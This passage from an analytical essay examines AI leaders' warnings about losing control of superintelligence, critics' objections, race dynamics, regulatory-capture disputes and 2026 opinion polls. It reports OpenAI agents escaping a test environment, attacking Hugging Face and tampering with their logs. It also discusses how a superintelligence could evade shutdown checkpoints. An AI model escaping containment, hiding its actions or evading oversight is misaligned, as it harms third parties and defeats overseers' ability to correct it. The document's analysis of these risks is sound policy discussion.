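A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

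Amodei worries mainly that developers will build models carelessly and get systems with the wrong aims. But Altman and Brockman say that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. People would then be unable to tell whether its decisions were good, and could only trust it. If they are right, careful engineering isn't enough, because the danger comes from the gap in ability.

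They suggest setting the thresholds using perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. A score of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues reported in 2022, in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, that even fairly small models beat people at this task, so perplexity has no obvious human-level score from which to set a limit "relative to people".

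Altman and Brockman would look at monitorability for the first threshold, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. They say that following models has become harder as they have improved. This is a more practical test, and monitorability directly affects whether anyone could notice a system going wrong in time to stop it.

The two companies' plans differ most in who decides. Amodei wants a law, with officials or licensed testers who can say no. Altman and Brockman rely on standards shared by the companies. Diario TI observed that they don't say where the first limit lies, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Amodei did welcome OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores as a step towards a common measure.

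Altman and Brockman end by promising that OpenAI would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant humans losing control over the future. The promise binds OpenAI only if OpenAI itself decides that building it would have that result. A sceptic could fairly ask them to name in advance a test result that would make them stop.

### Who changed position

Altman changed his policy. In 2023 he thought trying to stop superintelligence was too risky, in 2025 he opposed prior approval, and in November 2026 he wanted the most capable systems to meet shared conditions before they advanced. He acknowledged the shift in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reprinted, calling it "not a natural position" for him. In 2026 he returned to the alarm he had voiced in 2015, before OpenAI was founded, and this time added a proposal. That September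 he had already warned the UN Security Council about both loss of control and the danger that one company, person or country could use AI to impose its will on everyone else. Rai recounts that Altman told the council companies shouldn't take excessive risks just to stay ahead of competitors, and that he asked for international standards and faster reporting of incidents.

Amodei's view of the danger has barely changed in three years, but between January and September 2026 his proposed remedy shifted from transparency to compulsory tests and then to a deliberate slowdown.

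There is less evidence that Hassabis has changed his position. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's September essay, whose plan includes an agreement among governments. In Dublin in October, he called the hacking incidents early warning shots and said that major ones could come as soon as 2027. According to Rai, he proposed an international body that would assess powerful systems and could require them to be certified. This would be a global pact on standards, which is less than a pact to slow down, and it is consistent with the warning he signed in 2023.

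Musk replied to Amodei, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly did not treat this as support for the whole plan. On a podcast that month, Musk suggested that companies test one another's models before release. The proposal is new and fairly undemanding. He had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, so if anything he now asks for less. Suleyman had argued for limits on superintelligence a year before Altman and Brockman did, but got far less attention for it.

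### Why a sincere believer might build

The simplest explanation for why these leaders warn of the danger and keep building is that they like money and influence and don't mean what they say. But a leader can sincerely believe the danger is real and also profit from the conclusion he draws from that belief. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but still objected to letting the company that is winning the race set its speed.

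There is still a coherent case for building. Someone who expects others to build superintelligence anyway may think he can reduce the danger more by competing with them. He can study the newest models, set an example that competitors copy, and speak to governments as someone whose agreement they need. He may also believe, as Amodei does, that delay harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

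An example with two companies and invented numbers illustrates the central argument. Suppose that A and B are the only companies able to build superintelligence, that they are equally careful, and that only the first system to arrive matters.

| What the companies do | Chance of losing control (invented) |
|---|---|
| A and B race | 20% |
| A stops and B continues | 18% |
| A and B both slow down | 6% |

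If A stops, B still builds superintelligence and is only slightly less rushed, so the risk falls by two percentage points. If both slow down, they have time to fix what goes wrong, and the risk falls by 14 points. A's chief executive can therefore believe in the danger, keep building and campaign for a joint slowdown without contradicting himself. He can also choose assumptions for the table that favour staying. If he assumes B is the more careless company, the risk might rise to 22 per cent when A leaves, and quitting would look irresponsible.

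The result depends heavily on assuming that only the first system matters. Suppose instead that each company's system has an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) if both companies build, and 10 per cent if A stops. A single company can then nearly halve the danger by stopping, and Irving is right. A takeover by superintelligence would fit the first assumption, but the Hugging Face attack fits the second better, since OpenAI's agents did their damage without being the first to reach any milestone.

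Even on the original table's figures, A's executive can't justify staying just by saying that stopping achieves little. If losing control meant that everyone died, a two-point cut in the risk would save about 160 million lives on average. He needs to show that staying makes the joint slowdown more likely. If stopping never persuades B, staying is the safer choice only when it brings at least a one in seven chance of an agreement, because one seventh of the 14 points gained from an agreement equals the two points he gives up by staying. If a dramatic exit would itself have a one in ten chance of getting B to slow down, the chance of an agreement from staying has to be about 23 per cent. An executive who uses this defence should be able to say roughly how likely an agreement is and what he has done lately to make it more likely.

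The example also leaves out the possibility that a third company or a foreign government could spoil the agreement, or that the two sides might not want the same thing. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with four possible outcomes. In one, called Trust, both sides would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat. The invented companies above are in that position, and inspections could help them. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei's export controls rest on a similar assumption about China. In the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply doesn't end it.

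B's chief executive can read the same table and reach the same conclusion about A, and so can the head of any company that joins later. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people need rules that still work if they are wrong, including rules that help them tell whether racing to build a dangerous technology first is the best path or a "hubristic self-delusion". Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic loses faith in building AI safely. That promise would be the kind of rule Saunders wants if Anthropic published a description of the evidence that would change its mind and let someone else judge whether that evidence had appeared.

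## Leaders, officials and scholars who reject the warnings

President Donald Trump, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose slowing AI down, and several well-known scholars think that talk of extinction does more harm than good. Some of these critics say the danger is exaggerated and a slowdown would do more harm than it prevented. Others say the warnings mainly benefit the companies issuing them, or that nobody has the evidence to support them. The critics often disagree with one another. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who considers talk of existential risk a diversion, wants much stricter rules for AI companies, while Trump wants lighter ones.

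### The danger is small and delay is expensive

Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In June 2023, a week after the heads of the leading companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, he published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build and control, and that expecting it to decide to kill anyone is a "category error" because it has no evolved urge to survive. He expected AI to improve medicine, education and science, and saw the real danger as China taking the lead. In a manifesto that October, he added that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". People who hold this view are known as accelerationists.

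His point about evolution doesn't address safety researchers' worry that a capable system with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous even without a survival instinct. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were only trying to score better on a test.

His point about the lives lost to delay is stronger. Suppose advanced AI would prevent one death in ten. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion). Someone who puts the risk at one per cent, and thinks a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, should therefore accept the delay. An accelerationist has to believe either that the risk is far smaller or that the delay wouldn't reduce it.

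Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Prize with Hinton and Bengio, makes the best-known technical argument that the risk is small. In May 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he wrote that people need at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before they urgently work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. He compared the worry to demanding safety rules for jet airliners in 1925. He thinks language models lack a real understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, and that engineers will gradually make their successors safe, as they did with aircraft.

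But engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, which nobody could do after a permanent loss of control. The agents of July 2026 ran on language models and kept up an attack for days. LeCun may still be right that such models won't reach human-level intelligence, but the attack shows that they can escape their makers' supervision without it.

Other sceptics accept that superintelligence could be dangerous but expect people to stop it in time. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he thought AI did pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.) Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument. According to this argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after several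 checkpoints, and people could intervene at each one. They would have to build the system, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons and fail to switch it off.

Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints weak because a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could earn money, hack its way to weapons and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They have more hope for the decision not to build such a system, but that requires people to recognise the danger in advance and every builder to hold back. No leading laboratory paused after the 2023 letter. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised that letter.

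Their criticism of the later checkpoints relies on defining superintelligence as better than people at nearly everything. A system that was very good at research but bad at deception might well get caught. The Hugging Face attack is a partial test, with evidence for both sides. People did notice and contain the agents, but the first to notice worked for the victim, and the agents had already tampered with their logs.

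### Why critics think a slowdown wouldn't help

Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. In a podcast interview in January 2026, he said respected people had done a lot of damage with end-of-the-world stories. He thought such stories scared people away from investing in work that would make AI safer and more useful. He resigned in November 2026 over an unrelated scandal but returned 11 days later (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

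Huang has a point about the past, since Amodei also thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. But Amodei disagrees with him about today's models and wants more time to study them.

ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown in mid-September 2026 and, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), cited Meta's decision to hold back a model. If each company can tell when to wait, an agreement seems unnecessary, but a company making this decision doesn't bear all the risk. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI sealed its test environment.

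President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China close the gap, as InfoCom reported, and in late September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. His government has still intervened when it saw a security reason to do so. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, an order that concerned who could use the models rather than the risk of losing control of them. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it shut everyone out, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026).

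The gap does look small on some measures. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, notes that a model published on 4 November by the Chinese company Moonshot AI came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one ranking. A law that applied only to American companies wouldn't slow Moonshot, which is a serious objection to a long pause by the United States alone. It is a much weaker objection to outside evaluators or a two-week wait, which would barely affect a race measured in months.

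Safety advocates also reply that building advanced AI first is no use if nobody can control it. Chinese officials seem to share some of this concern. Hot Air mentions that China's AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement. Yet when Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay, a foreign ministry spokesman complained about "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Beijing may be worried about runaway AI and also distrust an American company that wants to cut off its supply of chips.

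### Does fear sell AI?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. In May 2025, while he held that post, he said on his podcast that Amodei had a habit of turning legitimate concerns into the most sensational headlines. He agreed that it was fair to worry about superintelligence escaping human control, but he thought people were hyping the risk far beyond the evidence and suspected "an agenda", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

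The warnings may serve as advertising, since calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that for some people doom forecasts might be partly a marketing strategy. The timing has made others suspicious. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, pointed out that the warnings had returned just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei's second essay followed 11 days later, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

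If the warnings are a form of advertising, we would expect companies to warn about the impressive powers of future models, say little about embarrassing failures, and gain customers or investors as a result. The rise in the share price after the essay fits this explanation, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the essay for other reasons. Anthropic's announcement that its models had broken into three organisations fits poorly, although staying silent would have been risky after OpenAI's admission.

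A column republished by Dossier in November 2026 makes nearly the opposite complaint about Amodei, blaming his "creepy, apocalyptic messaging" for turning Americans against AI and urging him to talk up the benefits. The same warnings could in principle impress investors and frighten voters, but a company that needs friendly politicians would be taking a big risk by issuing them. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

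Advertising also can't explain warnings from people with nothing to sell. Bostrom published his book years before ChatGPT existed, and Hinton left Google in 2023. Coxon is harder to classify because his critics doubt his independence. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belong to people whose groups get money through a fund that directs the donations of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. But someone who sincerely fears AI might well back both the company he considers most careful and the campaigners who warn about AI. The funding shows that these people know and support one another, but not whether they believe what they say.

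In October 2026 Sacks offered a different explanation, calling Amodei's September essay an alibi. 历史的进城 (2026) translated his remarks into Chinese in *萨克斯称Anthropic控制AI节奏呼吁实为RSI不在场证明*. Sacks reasoned that Amodei must have known the whole world would never agree to slow down, so the essay let him say he had tried and then carry on. A sincere leader who failed to get an agreement would behave in much the same way, except that he would have given up more to make an agreement more likely.

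### Would the rules shut out rivals?

The other possible agenda is regulatory capture. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen borrowed an economist's story about the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers supported because it brought them customers. He cast the sincere safety advocates as the Baptists and company executives who would profit from tough rules as the bootleggers. On this theory, many of the people who repeat a warning can sincerely believe it even if it helps a few companies get rich.

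Townhall cites the airlines as a precedent. They gained so much influence over their regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, that it never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. Safety audits could have a similar effect because they cost roughly the same whatever the company's size. A hypothetical compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.1 per cent of income for a company earning $20 billion but 40 per cent for a start-up earning $50 million.

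Sacks has made this charge since at least October 2025. In August 2026 he compared Amodei's plan for federal testing to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China won. By 1 December he had answered Amodei's second essay, writing that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious" and asking whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists were doing, Freedom Bunker reported.

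Sacks's best evidence is the computing threshold in the bill that Anthropic circulated in October. Amodei says the rules he supports apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. But the draft counts a model as "frontier" if its training took 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, while today's leading models take about 10<sup>27</sup>, according to Hot Air. A model trained with one per cent of the leaders' computing power would therefore qualify. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher than the draft does. In a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would eventually cover "most of Silicon Valley".

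Anthropic denies seeking regulatory capture and points to exemptions for smaller developers in laws it has supported. Congress could also easily change the limit, for example by setting it at a fixed share of the largest training run to date. Anthropic's response to such an amendment would be a good test of whether it is seeking capture.

Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and said it would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic promised a revision,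 according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Both complaints could be right, since a law can cover too many companies and require too little of each. But light duties do little to keep rivals out. The draft looks more like an attempt to prevent a stricter law, which would also be self-interested. Carney (2026) anticipated something like this a month earlier in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that big companies don't need to capture rules they helped create.

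Critics also worry about the proposed inspectors. Amodei named METR as an example of a group that could work inside the companies, but Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Rivals would have good reason to object if an evaluator's backers owned shares in a competitor. Amodei's November plan would partly address this concern by letting the government supply its own evaluators.

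On 13 September 2026 Sacks, then chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, challenged Amodei and Altman in a post. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so if their unreleased models frighten them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that caution was also good business, since both companies could be sued over a damaging cyberattack and customers want predictable models. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprinted the post. Irving, who fears AI far more than Sacks does, had the same complaint about companies that say they can't stop alone.

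Antitrust law might prevent the two companies from agreeing on a speed, but it doesn't prevent either from slowing down by itself. Anthropic later postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The delay met part of Sacks's challenge but didn't soften his position, because Anthropic was still asking for a law.

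### How much a motive matters

Even a self-interested warning may be true. Suppose a sprinkler salesman tells a building's owner that its wiring is dangerous, and she had put the chance of that at 20 per cent. If he says the same thing to everyone, she has learned nothing and should stay at 20 per cent. If he warns every owner whose wiring is dangerous but only half of those whose wiring is safe, her estimate should rise to about 33 per cent. His commission doesn't make the wiring safer in either case, so it is sensible to inspect it.

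Some critics of the warnings have financial interests too. Huang sells AI chips, Zuckerberg runs a competing laboratory, and Andreessen and Sacks invest in start-ups that new rules might burden. Anyone who ignores Amodei because of his shares should ignore these four too. That would leave scholars such as Hinton and Bengio, who support the warnings, and Gebru and Arvind Narayanan, who reject them. They disagree just as much, with far less money at stake.

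### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, the most developed alternative to the warnings, by Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which both changed the world, rather than to a separate species. They describe today's AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and base their policy recommendations on that view. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough.

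Narayanan and Kapoor's case relies heavily on the difference between inventing a method and putting it to use. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades, with time to correct mistakes, because hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new technology slowly while they reorganise their work and show that the technology is safe. They also distinguish what a system can do from what people allow it to do. Operators can limit its permissions, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other hazardous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences that would help no matter what goes wrong over restrictions that leave powerful AI in a few hands.

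Narayanan still calls AI "a technology to be taken seriously" (Persuasion, 2026). He and Kapoor agree with some of their opponents about the next few years. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), members of both camps accept that AI will work mostly as an ordinary tool until strong artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at nearly all tasks) arrives, if it does. They also expect AI to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029. They disagree about what happens if AI gets past that stage and begins to improve itself.

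The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* claims that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. This argument about motives is no better than the ones aimed at Amodei. A stronger objection is that slow adoption gives little protection against failures inside the company before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, before any customer had adopted them. Automated AI research would also take place mostly out of public view.

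The attack supports Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations. Tighter permissions and closer monitoring might well have prevented it, and OpenAI could have put both in place. But the attack doesn't show whether those measures would work against a much more capable system.

A related argument blames human weakness. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, bias or malice.
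2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. They have other good reasons to do that anyway.
4. If so, they have little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

They first dispute the last premise, arguing that people can work on both problems and that finding out which failings matter most may require studying takeovers. The first premise is also doubtful, since researchers who each behave sensibly might create something dangerous when others combine their results. A defender could call that a failing too, but then every accident with any technology would count as human weakness, and the argument would no longer be about AI in particular.

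### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

After Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reissued their 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that if two people announced an 80 per cent chance of aliens landing within ten years, anyone would demand to see the evidence. Yet a percentage about AI sounds authoritative, they say, because people are used to percentages that come from a tested method.

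Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons it can explain. There are no past extinctions by AI to count, as insurers count car accidents, and no theory from which to calculate the odds, as there is for the path of an asteroid. Forecasters have to rely on judgement, and nobody can check whether someone who is good at predicting elections is also good at predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accuse forecasters of dishonesty, and Narayanan advises a project that surveys experts about AI.

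Benthall shows the gap with a standard formula, in which risk equals hazard times exposure times vulnerability. The exposure includes everyone alive and everyone who might live later, but the hazard is just "AI", which is too vague to measure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, likewise complained that Hubinger's 10 per cent sounded scientific but had no data behind it.

Safety researchers can concede most of this. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Hinton, who called 10 per cent "not unreasonable", also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The break-even sum for a year's delay has the same weakness, because nobody can measure how much a year would reduce the risk. But the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't show that the risk is close to zero, and a government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate, even if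 it never states one.

Some of the warnings don't include a percentage. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Christiano said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His statement is vaguer than Hubinger's figure and just as hard to test. The record of agents escaping their test environments is much easier to explain to the public, and it justifies better containment and compulsory incident reports. Whether it also justifies a ban on superintelligence depends on a guess about what comes next.

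### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender think the warnings are also a political mistake. The pause letter of March 2023 cited a paper they had written with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the dangers of large language models. Within days the four published a reply saying the letter used imaginary future risks to draw attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic text and images. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose how they build their systems and hold them accountable for the results.

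Swoboda and colleagues set out this argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for either. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment, and executives were influential in policy long before they signed letters about extinction. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Attention isn't fixed either, because people who start to worry about one danger from AI may notice others. Researchers have since tested this in experiments.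 Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, cleaning biased material out of training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover.

Their evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, before the warnings dominated the news. Harford thinks AI now also distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and counting deepfake bills can't show whether he is right. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that putting superintelligence at the centre of AI safety drives away people who care about other harms, and want a "big tent" movement instead.

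One set of rules sought in Congress might serve both those who warn about losing control of AI and those who reject the warnings. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-author of the FRONTIER Act, wants independent experts to test leading models and rules on when companies are liable for harm, according to Freedom Bunker. Gebru and Bender asked for similar accountability in 2023, and Christiano could support it for different reasons.

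## How many people fear losing control of AI

Whether Congress passes such rules depends partly on voters, and by the autumn of 2026 most Americans told pollsters that advanced AI worried them. But pollsters rarely asked directly about losing control. They usually asked about human extinction, general harm or the speed of development, and since 2023 the share of respondents who expressed worry has ranged from 9 to about 80 per cent, depending largely on the question.

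### American polls in September and October 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very concerned (38 per cent) or somewhat concerned (35 per cent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*.

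For Politico, the London polling firm Public First asked 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September how large the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent called it almost certain, 20 per cent significant and 26 per cent moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The total is 63 per cent, ten points below Quinnipiac's. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* reports that 15 per cent thought the risk very small, 7 per cent saw none and 15 per cent didn't know. Only about 2 per cent didn't answer Quinnipiac's question. Among people who gave Politico a definite answer, 74 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, so much of the gap between the two polls may come from how many people said they didn't know.

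CBS News and YouGov came closer to asking about control when they surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to do harm (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Fear of models acting on their own still isn't quite fear of losing control, because a model could harm people this way and its makers could then switch it off.

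The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under "human control". This shows how many people value human control, but not how many fear losing it, since people can think it very important that bridges stay up without worrying about crossing one.

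The September polls came soon after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent of 1,277 adults said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The polls may therefore have measured a brief scare.

General pessimism about AI had hardly changed, though. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, months before the attack on Hugging Face. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, but with a margin of error of 3 points, that rise could easily be chance.

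### What the 73 per cent are afraid of

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. Fifty-two per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Two per cent volunteered that neither would happen, and 12 per cent had no opinion.

If 100 people answered in exactly these proportions, 73 would be concerned about human survival and 33 would fear autonomous agents more than misuse. Even if all 33 were among the 73, the other 40 would have given a different answer, and most of them would probably have chosen misuse. If instead the 33 included all 27 people who didn't report concern about survival, only six people would both be concerned about survival and fear agents more.

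So between 6 and 33 per cent of Americans fall into both groups. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because someone who isn't worried about survival has less reason to pick runaway agents as the bigger danger. But even at 33 per cent, more than half of the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's headline didn't put autonomous AI ahead of misuse. Citing the 73 per cent as the share of Americans who fear losing control of AI therefore overstates what Quinnipiac found.

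Quinnipiac made people choose between the two dangers, so the third of Americans who chose losing control doesn't include those who fear it but think misuse is worse. CBS News asked about each danger separately and found majorities worried about both. The two can also be hard to tell apart. A respondent who had read about the Hugging Face attack might blame OpenAI's managers for it and answer that humans are the problem, although researchers would call the attack an early failure of control.

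Most Americans seem to worry at least somewhat about AI acting on its own, and about a third seem to worry more about that than about what people will do with AI.

### How the parties changed places

YouGov has asked a similar question since April 2023, when 46 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The share was down to 37 per cent in March 2025 and back up to 43 per cent that June, when the poll surveyed 1,112 adult citizens (YouGov, 2025). The increase is only just larger than sampling error would explain, but the earlier fall is clearer. Concern fell after the first wave of warnings in 2023 rather than growing steadily as AI improved.

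The bigger change was among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with this fear rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Chance can't plausibly explain the 19-point rise among liberals. Even if only 250 of them had answered each time, sampling error could account for a difference of only about 9 points.

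Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) found a similar shift on a much broader question, whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Between 2023 and June 2026, the share who were more concerned fell from 59 to 49 per cent among Republicans and rose from 46 to 56 per cent among Democrats. The national figure was 52 per cent in both years because the parties moved in opposite directions. Most of the change was among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties barely changed.

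Pew finished its survey before the Hugging Face attack became public, so the summer's incidents can't have caused this reversal. A more likely cause is that people follow their party's leaders. Republicans were still more worried than Democrats in Pew's 2024 survey, but the two parties were equally worried in 2025, when Trump returned to office and began to promote AI. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. Over those years, Democrats also became much more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs, which could have raised their general concern about AI without making them more afraid of losing control of it.

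The two parties' voters are closer on the danger itself than these trends might suggest. In the Politico poll, 70 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, as did 60 per cent of Trump voters. According to the breakdown in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17 per cent of each group called destruction almost certain. Most of the gap came from the next answer down, "significant" risk, which 26 per cent of Harris voters and 17 per cent of Trump voters chose.

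The gap between the parties is wider on how serious AI's risks are in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called them very serious in a survey of 18 to 21 September. That question covers everything from lost jobs to faked videos, so a Republican who dismisses most of those risks may still fear an AI that nobody can stop. In the AP-NORC poll, most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

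### Russia and Britain

A Russian survey asked about losing control more directly than any of these American polls. From 3 to 6 November 2026, the polling firm Russian Field and the science magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether fears that AI's further development could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Eighteen per cent called the fears definitely justified, 41 per cent somewhat justified and 31 per cent exaggerated, while 10 per cent couldn't say. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reported that more than 60 per cent found the fears justified, but its own figures add up to 59 per cent.

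The wording is good because it offers both views and specifically mentions control. But it doesn't measure how afraid people are, since someone can think other people's fear is justified without feeling much fear themselves.

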